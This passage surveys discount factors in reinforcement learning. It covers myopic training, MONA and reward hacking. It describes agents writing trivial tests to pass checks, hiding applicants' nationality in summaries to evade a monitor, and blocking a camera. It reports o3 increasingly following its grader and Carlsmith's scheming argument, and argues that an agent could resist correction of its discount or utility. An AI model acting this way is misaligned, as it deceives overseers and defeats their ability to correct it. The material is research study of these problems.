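Liu and colleagues tested the effect of γ with Qwen3 1.7B on a game in which the agent guesses a number from 1 to 50 and learns after each guess whether the hidden number is higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time and never needs more than six guesses. At lower values of γ, agents took fewer turns, approaching the 5.6 that the researchers give as the optimum.

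An agent trained at γ = 0.9 guessed 25, 12, 18, 21, 23 and finally 22, and it named binary search as its strategy. An agent trained at γ = 0.999 started with 14 and 22, later repeated a guess, and ran out of guesses after ten.

If only the reward for the right number is counted, finding it on the fifth guess instead of the tenth raises the return from 0.991 to 0.996 at γ = 0.999, and from 0.39 to 0.66 at γ = 0.9. The larger difference is much easier to learn from. Developers can get a similar effect without discounting by limiting the number of turns, but then they have to tune the limit. Liu and colleagues set γ to 0.9 by default for games and for questions that require a search engine, and to 1 for everything else.

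Discounting matters less when there are few turns. In *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, Ding, Le and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B to solve maths problems by writing and running code in at most three turns. In a three-turn attempt, the first turn gets 81% of the final reward at γ = 0.9 and 25% at γ = 0.5.

| γ per turn | MATH 500 | AIME 2024 | Average |
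|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70.6% | 20.2% | 45.4% |
| 0.7 | 72.8% | 17.5% | 45.1% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 21.3% | 46.9% |
| 1 | 72.2% | 20.2% | 46.2% |

Ding and colleagues conclude that γ = 0.9 is best, but the comparison between 0.9 and 1 may not be fair. Their full method also gives a wrong attempt partial credit if its code resembles the code in correct attempts. The scores at γ = 0.9 are identical to those of the full method, and the scores at γ = 1 are identical to those of a version without partial credit, so the two runs may have differed in partial credit as well as in γ. When they added discounting without partial credit, the average fell from 46.2% to 45.3%. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer 0.9 to 1.

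### The length tax

Longer tasks give a clearer result. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. A typical task is to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off all the other alarms. The attempt succeeds only if automatic checks confirm every change.

ProCredit runs these checks after every turn during training and rewards the agent for each additional check that passes. It combines credit from comparing whole attempts at the same task, without discounting, with credit from comparing the returns from individual turns. Ma and colleagues changed γ only in the turn-level comparison. They measured the share of test tasks that agents of three sizes completed, averaged over three training runs.

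| Training | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
| ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | 68.5% | 68.2% | 65.1% |
| ProCredit, γ = 0.95 only if all attempts succeed | 71.7% | 73.6% | 74.3% |
| ProCredit, γ = 1 | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |

Raising γ from 0.95 to 1 added about 3, 10 and 13 points to the three models' scores. The smallest model's gain is about as large as the variation between runs, but the other two gains are clearly larger. At γ = 0.95, discounting cancelled the entire benefit of the extra rewards for the two larger models, which did worse than with plain GRPO, and the largest model did worst.

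Ma and colleagues explain the loss as a length tax. If an agent adds a turn that changes nothing, such as reading a list again, all later rewards arrive one turn later, and their discounted value at every earlier turn falls by a fraction 1−γ. At γ = 0.95, each extra turn reduces that value by 5%, even if the turn was a sensible check. The first turn of a successful attempt is credited with 63% of the final reward if the attempt takes 10 turns, but 23% if it takes 30.

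They looked for this effect in groups of attempts that had all succeeded at the same task. At γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of the groups. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, this happened in only 5% to 16%.

When discounting applies only to these groups (third row of the table), scores at 9B and 35B are still more than four points lower than with no discounting, even though all the attempts succeeded and preferring the shortest should not harm the task in question. A likely reason is that the same network handles every task, so learning to finish early on easy tasks carries over to tasks that need more steps. The theory of Ayoub and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing complete policies on all tasks at once, but training adjusts the network one batch at a time.

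The rest of the loss, which was more than half of the total for the two larger models, came from discounting groups in which some or all attempts had failed. The penalty on longer successful attempts therefore can't be the only problem.

### When the shorter policy wins

Whether γ below 1 helps depends on what the agent gives up by finishing sooner. Suppose one policy succeeds 80% of the time in 20 turns, and another succeeds 70% of the time in 10. Their expected returns are 0.8γ¹⁹ and 0.7γ⁹. At γ = 0.95 these are 0.30 and 0.44, so training favours the shorter policy although it fails more often. At γ = 0.99 they are 0.66 and 0.64, so training favours the policy that succeeds more often. The returns are equal at γ = 0.987, where γ¹⁰ = 0.7/0.8.

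In general, the break-even value is

γ = (success rate of the shorter policy / success rate of the longer policy)^(1 / extra turns)

In the guessing game, binary search is faster than other strategies and at least as reliable, so any γ below 1 favours it and there is no break-even value. Lowering γ only makes the advantage easier to detect. On AppWorld, agents often need the extra turns. Ma and colleagues sorted the test tasks into three levels of difficulty and reported turns and success rates for two model sizes, enough to estimate the break-even γ in each case.

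| Model and tasks | γ = 1 | γ = 0.95 | Break-even γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, easy | 93.3% in 18.4 turns | 92.6% in 15.5 turns | 0.997 |
| 4B, medium | 73.8% in 23.9 turns | 69.0% in 20.2 turns | 0.982 |
| 4B, hard | 20.2% in 33.7 turns | 17.9% in 29.3 turns | 0.973 |
| 9B, easy | 95.2% in 16.4 turns | 88.6% in 14.0 turns | 0.971 |
| 9B, medium | 78.7% in 21.5 turns | 64.8% in 18.0 turns | 0.946 |
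| 9B, hard | 19.4% in 31.2 turns | 9.8% in 24.1 turns | 0.908 |

For the 4B model, all three values are above 0.95. The agent succeeded less often but used fewer turns, and the trade was worthwhile by the discounted measure. It was also worthwhile for the 9B model on easy tasks, although success fell by more than six points there.

On hard tasks, the 9B model trained with discounting succeeded half as often and used seven fewer turns. At γ = 0.95, saving seven turns makes up for losing only about 30% of successes, so the agent was worse even by the discounted measure. This estimate is rough because it uses average turn counts for all attempts and ignores rewards for partial progress. But it suggests that the low γ also made learning less effective at 9B, perhaps because the early turns of long attempts got so little credit.

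The break-even discount factor also depends on the unit of discounting. If one policy succeeds 80% of the time and another succeeds 70% of the time with 1,000 fewer tokens, the first has the higher discounted return only when γ is above 0.99987 per token. At 0.99, which is standard for Atari games, the second would have a much higher return.

Users may want different trade-offs between success rate and number of turns. Someone who wants a quick draft might prefer 70% success in 10 turns, while someone fixing a bug in important software might prefer 80% in 20. Yang and colleagues describe LCPO, a method that trains a model to keep to a length stated in the prompt. Developers could similarly pair instructions such as "work quickly" with a lower γ during training and "take your time" with a γ of 1. The instruction would then indicate which discount to use, as the policy number did for the single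 network in Agent57.

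## Agents trained with a discount of zero

In the cases so far, developers shortened the horizon to make learning easier or responses shorter. A designer can also set γ to 0 for safety. The agent then learns only from the reward of the present step, so its training gives it no reason to give up reward now to influence what happens later.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a system that recommends news articles and scores higher the better it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by improving its predictions or by changing its audience, for instance by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Most developers would call changing the audience cheating, but it is hard to write a reward that rules out every version of it. Driving readers away raises the score only later, though, so a learner with γ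 = 0 should have no incentive to do it.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it exists in the environment but the learner behaves as if it didn't. Hiding an incentive is weaker than forbidding the behaviour it rewards. A myopic recommender can still drive readers away by accident, and it has no incentive to keep them either.

### A prisoner's dilemma against the agent's own past

The researchers adapted the prisoner's dilemma to test whether γ = 0 hides such incentives. In the original game, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the adapted version, the agent plays each round against its own previous action.

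| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it is optimal only if γ is above 0.5. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. At γ = 0, the agent should defect every time. Defecting is the desired behaviour here because it shows that the agent ignores the later effects of its actions. An agent fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

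The agent's policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting. It trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, at γ = 0. On their own, these agents almost always passed.

### Adding population-based training

Population-based training (PBT) trains many networks in parallel and tunes their settings along the way. After every T steps of ordinary training, it ranks the networks, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and makes small random changes to the settings. Here PBT tuned only the learning rate, but it also copies the network's parameters, whereas the outer loop in the meta-gradient methods affects the network only through settings such as γ.

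Krueger and colleagues added PBT without changing the rewards or the agents' own γ of 0. In large populations, the agents now often failed the test. Failures became more common as the population grew from 10 agents to 100 and 1,000, because a larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent for PBT to copy. Shortening the interval T also made failures more common, because it gave PBT more chances to copy agents between the ordinary updates.

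The effect of the interval may seem backwards, since a longer interval sounds like a longer horizon. But PBT ranked the agents by their reward on the last step of the interval alone, and agents learned to cooperate even at T = 1. The payoffs explain how a score from a single step can favour cooperation. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p, and the probability that it cooperated on the previous step is q. Its expected reward is

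q − p/2 − 1/2

At γ = 0, REINFORCE credits each action only with the current reward. The action can't raise that reward through q, which depends on the agent's past, so REINFORCE lowers p. PBT also uses the reward from one step, but it compares whole agents, each with a different past. An agent whose policy has been stable for a while has q = p, so its expected reward is (p − 1)/2. This reward rises with p, so PBT pushes p up.

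Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The example omits ordinary training, and after every step PBT replaces the worst agent with a copy of the best. They work through the first two steps and describe the result as a repeating cycle. The table continues their calculation under the same rules.

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | What PBT does |
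|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 0.5 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | copies agent 1 over agent 2 |
| 2 | defects, −0.5 | defects, 0.5 | cooperate, 0 | copies agent 2 over agent 1 |
| 3 | defects, −0.5 | defects, −0.5 | cooperate, 0 | copies a cooperator over agent 1 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −0.5 | cooperate, 0 | copies a cooperator over agent 1 |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −0.5 | cooperate, 0 | copies a cooperator over agent 2 |

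A defector has the highest reward in each of the first two steps, and defection spreads to a second agent. At the third step, both defectors score below the cooperators, and PBT then replaces them one after the other. None of the agents look ahead, and each policy is a single probability, which cannot encode a plan. Cooperation survives because PBT removes agents whose earlier defections have lowered their own rewards.

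### Two ways around a discount of zero

PBT might also favour cooperation just because it acts over a longer period than the inner loop. Krueger and colleagues tried two other algorithms to separate this effect from that of each agent's past.

The first replaced PBT with a second REINFORCE algorithm as the outer loop, which adjusted the agent's parameters to raise the sum of its last T rewards. This outer loop does have a horizon in the ordinary sense, equal to T. Agents became cooperative only when T was greater than 1. When T = 1, the sum is a single reward, and the interval contains no earlier action that could have raised it.

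The second was Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop. Its estimate for each action is the average reward that action has received so far, and 10% of the time it picks an action at random. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, so the agent would defect. But the agent usually repeats its last action, so it mostly receives 0 for cooperating after cooperation and −0.5 for defecting after defection.

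The agent learned to defect in 20 of 30 runs. In the other 10, it cooperated most of the time, and its estimates for cooperating and defecting stayed close together at about −0.07. Whenever the estimate for defecting rose above the other, the agent defected several times in a row and received −0.5 on most of those steps, which lowered the estimate again.

This failure occurred only when the researchers gave the agent one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and began each run as if it had just cooperated. Without that initialisation, the agent always learned to defect. With it, the cooperation persisted when they extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, though they did not prove that it would last forever. The case is contrived, but it shows that an algorithm with γ = 0 can fail to distinguish what an action causes from what usually accompanies it.

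### Swapping the environments

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step. An agent that cooperates still loses 0.5 in reward, but the next agent in that copy gets the benefit. In the formula above, q then depends on another agent's behaviour, so an agent that raises p only lowers its own reward.

Swapping reduced cooperation to about the level without PBT in most settings, and it stopped Q-learning agents from mostly cooperating in every run. The exception was small populations with short intervals, where cooperation still reached 20% with 10 agents and T = 1. One possible reason, which Krueger and colleagues don't test, is that frequent copying makes the agents in a small population alike, so a cooperative agent often inherits an environment from another cooperative agent.

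The remedy did not work in their simulation of news recommendation. The simulation had ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article raised their interest in its topic, and readers returned more often if they liked what they saw. The recommender was a small network trained by supervised learning to predict clicks, and PBT selected among 20 copies by accuracy every ten steps.

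With PBT, accuracy rose faster, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. The population usually ended up with a single type of reader. Some of this change happens with any recommender because the researchers built it into the simulation, but at accuracies above 60%, PBT produced more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Swapping made no significant difference to the amount of change. The copies of the environment become less alike as their readers change, so a recommender that suits one copy may not suit the next. A real service would have the same problem, and it would also have only one population of users.

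### Foresight from an overseer

A purely myopic agent is also not very useful. In the earlier choice between 1 point now and 10 points after 30 steps, it takes the single point. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the safety benefit of γ = 0 without this weakness. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step i, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

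rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The first term is the ordinary reward for the step. The second is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. In the example, an overseer who knows about the ten points can give 2 points of approval for starting to wait, so waiting scores higher than taking the single point even at γ = 0. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call this foresight-via-reward. They call it foresight-via-optimization when the agent's foresight comes from counting later rewards towards earlier actions.

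MONA is designed to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It targets hacks that need several steps, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting the gap. Ordinary training credits the first step with the reward from the second. Under MONA, the reward for the first step depends only on the overseer's judgment of it, and an overseer who doesn't understand why the agent is disabling a sensor is unlikely to approve.

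Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this using causal influence diagrams, which map the paths by which an action can affect a reward. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control current and later states, rewards and approval. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current ones, so it can still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action.

### Tests, loans and a camera

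The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the main experiments, both methods received the same rewards and approval and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not how much they covered. This rating had a tenth of the weight of the score for passing the tests, so ordinary training rewarded tests mainly for being easy to pass. When asked to sort a list, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Over ten runs, ordinary training led to higher measured rewards, but MONA's programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

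Removing the incentive for trivial tests doesn't by itself create one for thorough tests, since both can be correct. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, raises this objection with Lindner, one of MONA's designers. Lindner replies that the rating model probably scored broader tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team did not test a rating based on correctness alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the short horizon and how much from any extra credit for broader tests.

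The second environment involved loan applications. The model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

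MONA scored about 0.4, and the ordinary agent scored well above that. The monitor found almost nothing to penalise in either agent's summaries. The ordinary agent had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants, whom the data favoured, than for English ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary agent's score dropped sharply, while MONA's hardly changed.

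The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole, but the episode ends when a camera detects the first one going in. The agent can score twice by blocking the camera with a box. The designers want it to deliver one box and stop.

Here Farquhar and colleagues could vary the horizon directly, by counting rewards in full up to a fixed number of steps and ignoring the rest. With accurate approval, a horizon of one step gave the desired behaviour, and longer horizons led to camera-blocking. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of horizons. In another test, they started from a network that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA stopped the blocking. MONA can therefore remove the hack as well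 as keep an agent from discovering it.

### Approval that depends on results

The protection weakens if the overseer bases approval on what actually happens. In the loan task, the researchers tried approving each summary according to the decision that a separate, fixed model made from it. The agent still optimised one step at a time, but its approval for each summary now depended on the reward for the later decision. It again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because this led the fixed model to the rewarded decision.

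In the extreme case, the overseer waits until the episode ends, then bases its approval of each action on the total reward that followed. MONA is then the same as ordinary reinforcement learning, despite its one-step horizon. This agrees with Pitis's result that a suitable reward can make any optimal policy also optimal at γ = 0.

Forecasts can cause the same problem. Filan raises an argument by Richard Ngo that an overseer who imagines the future may like the outcome without noticing how the agent would bring it about. Filan sees the danger in an overseer who knows enough to foresee a high reward but too little to see that the method is bad. Lindner accepts that a hacking policy could then score best, but expects such cases to be rare when people judge the plans themselves and more plausible with a prediction market. In the loan task, for example, traders might spot the hidden nationality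 and correctly forecast a high reward, without telling the overseer why.

An accurate source of approval that doesn't depend on results is hard to build. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, trained two simple classifiers to predict intended behaviour and hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The table compares the best agent trained with this approval to the original results, which Heath took from the data files released with MONA.

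| Training in Camera Dropbox | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is only weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. Longer training could bring back either the intended behaviour or the hacking.

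### What the short horizon costs

By design, a MONA agent usually earns less measured reward than one trained on the total reward. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in their 2016 Go match. The move baffled experts but later turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would have had trouble approving it in advance. Giving up such moves would have no benefit in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. Giving up measured reward makes more sense when the reward is unreliable, as in the programming task, where the agent with the lower measured reward wrote the better programs.

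An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer. If the approval for an action equals the value an expert's own policy would achieve from the next state, an agent that always chooses the highest-rated action does at least as well as the expert. How much better it does is an open question, which Filan suggests testing by training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought reward hacking was still detectable and did limited harm. They also stress that a short horizon does not guarantee that an agent will avoid reward hacking, since the agent can still take the first step of a hack if that step happens to look good on its own.

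### Horizons that γ does not set

According to Heath, the code for the published version of Camera Dropbox trained with PPO sets γ to 1. The agent is still myopic because the program splits every episode into single-step episodes, which leaves no later reward for γ to multiply. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0 in their experiments, and PBT still produced agents that gave up immediate reward for more on the next step.

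The specified γ limits only which rewards the inner loop counts when it makes an action more or less likely. Any other process that changes or selects the same parameters has its own horizon, including population-based training, an overseer who looks at results, or a developer choosing between finished networks. Suppose a developer trains two agents on the prisoner's dilemma at γ = 0 and stops early, when one cooperates 5% of the time and the other 40%. Over a long test, their average rewards per step are −0.475 and −0.3 respectively, so the developer keeps the more cooperative one.

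Neither team tested this kind of selection on MONA agents. In Camera Dropbox, blocking the camera earns almost 2 points and the intended behaviour almost 1, so selection by total reward would probably favour even a single agent that blocked the camera, although every agent in the population had trained one step at a time.

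## Whether the horizon is a goal or a tool for the trained agent

The designer's measure of success, the learning algorithm, and the trained policy can each have a horizon. The designer might measure success by an undiscounted game score, for example. In the learning algorithm, γ sets how strongly later rewards affect the training of earlier actions. The trained policy has its own way of choosing between sooner and later outcomes.

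The horizon researchers care about, the one they train with, and the one the trained agent acts on can all differ. Most Atari researchers count a point the same whenever it comes but train at γ = 0.99, and neither choice determines how the trained network would handle a delay it never encountered in training. Krueger and colleagues found that some agents trained at γ = 0 still gave up immediate reward for a later gain.

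In most of the cases so far, the learning algorithm's horizon is clearly a tool for improving performance on the designer's measure. Developers chose γ by cross-validation, trial and error, or gradient descent, and kept the value that scored best. The implications for the policy are less clear.

### The argument from practice

Someone who thinks that the horizon is only a tool for the agent as well could argue like this:

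1. Designers change γ freely to improve a score that they measure in another way.
2. Training selects behaviour and does not write γ into the agent as something to value.
3. So a trained agent need not value its horizon.

The first premise is true of most of the cases, except tasks where γ is a real interest rate or a real risk. But it is a fact about designers, and a creature can have as a goal something that the process that shaped it favoured only as a means. Evolution favoured a taste for sugar because sugar supplies energy, yet people enjoy sweet food for its own sake and keep eating it when they have energy to spare. The conclusion therefore depends on the second premise.

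The best-known defence of something like that premise is Turner's (2022) essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which concerns reward in general rather than discounting. Turner argues that reward makes a network more likely to take certain actions in certain situations, and that this need not produce a network that aims at reward. Suppose a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which are mostly about rubbish. If the AI later learns what the button does, it has no habit of acting to get the button pressed. It even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the AI to press buttons, and it would then put less rubbish in the bin.

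Turner also rejects the argument that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that pursue reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward equally selects for reaching red objects.

The same reasoning applies to γ. In the earlier choice between 1 point now and 10 points after 30 steps, γ = 0.9 makes the later prize worth 0.42 points now. A network that calculates this and rejects the later prize earns the same as one that always takes the nearest point, so training on this choice alone can't favour one over the other.

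*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) generalises this point. In this model, a pattern of computation gains influence in a network to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to reinforce it. Quite different motivations can do this equally well. The agent might seek reward, seek a long-term goal that it can reach only by doing well in training, or have a collection of habits that each suit one kind of task. Which of these develops also depends on what the network learned before reinforcement learning, and on which motivation is simplest or needs the least reasoning. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), stresses that motivations that produce the same behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment.

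Training does not insert γ into the agent as a value, but the agent could still form a preference that resembles γ. We can therefore conclude only that a trained agent need not value γ.

### Agents that calculate with γ

The second premise is false for some agents. The planners in Jiang and colleagues' experiments maximised a formula that contained γ, so changing γ from 0.9 to 0.99 changes how such a planner ranks plans, with no further training. Turner limits the essay's claim to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy without planning through a model of the environment. In *when is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of the essay, one contributor points to the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero as systems that optimise for reward. These programs simulate future moves and prefer those with the highest total of estimated chance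 of winning and a bonus for exploration.

Whether a trained agent acts on a critic's discounted values depends on the algorithm. A critic trained at γ = 0.9 assigns a value of 0.42 to 10 points that are 30 steps away. A Q-learning agent chooses actions directly from such values, so it ranks actions by discounted return to the extent that its estimates are accurate. In PPO, the critic only helps train the actor, which can then run without it and outputs only action probabilities.

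A third possibility is that behaviour learned under a fixed γ generalises into real impatience. Suppose an agent trains at γ = 0.9 on many versions of the choice, with different waits. Waiting for 10 points is worthwhile for up to 21 steps, so the agent could learn a cutoff. If the prizes vary too, a single cutoff no longer works, because 100 points are worth a wait of up to 43 steps. It may then be easiest for the network to learn the general rule, which is to multiply the prize by 0.9 for each step of delay and compare the result with the immediate reward. It would apply this rule to prizes and delays it had never seen, and so would be impatient even though its programmers chose γ for convenience.

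The writer Gwern makes a parallel argument against Turner in the same discussion. A network has to choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network without memory learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it even after the reward moves to the right one. A network with a memory of its past rewards, trained by the same method, pulls the wrong lever a few times after the change and then switches, although its parameters are frozen. The training method contains no model of the environment, but it produces a network that tracks where the reward is and pursues it. Whether a network learns a habit or a calculation therefore depends on its architecture, its tasks and the amount of training.

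### Models that follow the grader

Experiments on language models bear on this dispute. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while an opposing authority such as the user prefers ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The difference in how often the two copies write comprehensions shows how far the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's.

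If a model starts to write comprehensions after learning that the grader likes them, it may be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. A single belief about the grader would not be enough to distinguish these explanations, so the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), contrasts the grader with someone else.

The researchers applied the method to several stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The model increasingly favoured the grader, while its preferences between the other authorities changed little and stayed close to zero. Its honesty also came to depend more on the grader. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that the task requires. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded had a far larger effect on whether it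 kept that promise late in the run than early on. As a check, the researchers measured a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. It favoured the grader by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results are evidence against a simple reading of Turner's essay, in which reinforcement learning leaves a model indifferent to reward. They do not show that the models value reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers a model that satisfies the grader to protect some other aim.

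If a model follows the grader, its horizon is better understood as a tool than as a goal. The model would presumably hurry if it believed that the grader discounted late answers, and stop hurrying once it believed otherwise.

### An offer to change 0.9 to 0.99

Suppose an agent trained at γ = 0.9 must choose between 1 point now and 10 points after 30 steps. Just before it chooses, someone offers to change its discount factor to 0.99. The agent will wait for the 10 points if it accepts the offer and take the 1 point if it declines.

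The answer depends on how the agent evaluates the two futures. If it uses γ = 0.9, declining is worth 1 and accepting is worth 0.42, so it declines unless accepting also brings more than 0.58 points immediately. If it uses the undiscounted task score, declining is worth 1 and accepting is worth 10, so it accepts and would give up as many as 9 points for the change.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out a general theory of such choices. In their model, an agent's action can also replace its future policy or its utility function, which says how good each moment is. The agent maximises the sum of these utilities, discounted by a fixed γ. They distinguish three kinds of agent:

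- A realistic agent predicts that its future self will act on the changed settings, but judges the results by its present utility function.
- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent judges by its present utility function, but assumes that its future self will go on acting as it would now.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that gives every situation the highest possible score. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it may change by accident and then perform badly. A realistic agent whose first policy is optimal will only change to policies that choose equally good actions according to its original utility function.

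They do not discuss an offer to change γ, but the result for realistic agents covers it because a new γ affects the agent's future policy. The table applies all three rules to the offer. The hedonistic row goes beyond their definition by assuming that the agent judges the future by the new γ as well as the new utility function.

| How the agent judges the offer | Value if it keeps 0.9 | Value if it changes to 0.99 | Answer |
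|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, at γ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.42 | Declines |
| Hedonistic | 1 | 7.4 | Accepts |
| Ignorant | 1 | 1 | Indifferent |
| By undiscounted task score | 1 | 10 | Accepts |

So an agent can rank outcomes by its horizon and still fail to protect that horizon. To protect it, the agent must also foresee what the change will do and judge the result by its present standard. Even a realistic agent has no reason to resist a change that doesn't affect its choices. For example, if the ten points were only 10 steps away, they would be worth 3.5 at γ = 0.9, and the agent would wait for them with either discount factor.

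Hyperbolic discounting gives a different result. The hyperbolic agent described earlier prefers the larger, later prize while both prizes are far off, but switches to the smaller one when it is close. If someone offers to fix its later choices to match its present preferences, a realistic agent of this kind should accept, changing its future discounting to preserve its present ranking of the prizes.

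The proof assumes the agent knows the consequences of every change it could make to itself. It also covers only changes the agent chooses. Everitt and colleagues do not model a learning algorithm's ordinary updates as self-modification, but they add that a realistic agent would resist designers who wanted to correct a mistaken utility function. By the same logic, an agent that ranked outcomes using γ = 0.9 and understood its training would have a reason to resist a schedule that raised γ.

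### Which agents could answer

Most of the agents in the earlier cases have no basis for answering the offer. The policy in the prisoner's dilemma experiments was a single probability. None of the actions available to the Atari agents or OpenAI Five changed γ, and the meta-gradient agents could not set it either. Raiman and colleagues' decoders extracted predictions of events from OpenAI Five, not a preference between horizons. In Bonnet and colleagues' experiments, a faulty test kept γ too low.

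A planner could evaluate a change to its γ if its programmers added the change to its model as an action. It would calculate the consequences with its current γ and, like the realistic agent, would not choose the change. Jiang and colleagues' planners had no such action, so they used γ to rank outcomes but could not evaluate whether to keep it.

Agent57 comes closest to choosing its own horizon in practice, because its bandit switches between discount factors according to the game score, moving to a longer or shorter horizon depending on which raises the score. But the designers gave the bandit that measure, and the networks that learn the discounted values do not select the discount factor.

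Of the systems in these cases, only language models could read the offer, work out the consequences and reply. The reply would still be hard to interpret. A model might decline because it had learned from books and articles how people, or fictional machines, respond to such offers. That may have little to do with how it weighs delays when it acts.

### Goals that reach beyond the episode

The policy's horizon could also be longer than the one used in training. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines this possibility in its study of whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later. An AI would have a reason to do that only if it cared about what happens after the training episode.

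Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit the developers find natural, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivised episode is the period over which an action's consequences influence the training updates. If the updates depend only on the first ten minutes after an action, training does not directly push the model to care about the eleventh. With γ below 1, the influence fades gradually rather than ending at a cutoff.

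He expects longer-term goals by default mainly because goals don't naturally come with time limits. A model trained to solve maths problems in five minutes may learn the goal of solving the problem, which still applies in the sixth minute. Making a model indifferent to everything after a deadline takes extra work, which developers may not know how to do.

The units of time add to this uncertainty, because a model may measure time in simulated steps, tokens or clicks, while the training episode ends at some point in calendar time. A limit of 100 clicks might cover a few seconds in a simulator and several days in an office. Reflection could also lengthen a goal's time horizon. A model might begin with a jumble of impulses to collect gold coins, think about what it really wants, and settle on collecting as many as possible over all time. Carlsmith is wary of this argument about reflection, because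 many thoughtful people choose to focus on the short term.

On the other hand, training doesn't directly push a model towards goals that outlast the episode, and it penalises such goals whenever pursuing them reduces reward within the episode. If the maths model spends its five minutes writing an appeal for future mathematicians to solve the problem, it gets a low score. Developers can strengthen this pressure by offering a model fewer coins now in exchange for more coins after the episode, and training it to refuse.

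Discounted training can make an agent impatient even if nobody intends it to. At γ = 0.9, an agent that waits 30 steps for 10 points gets a lower return than if it took 1 point now, so the updates make waiting less likely. But this happens only if the task makes the agent choose between early and later rewards. Otherwise, an agent that cares equally about all future points can earn the same return as an impatient one, and a low γ doesn't change its goal.

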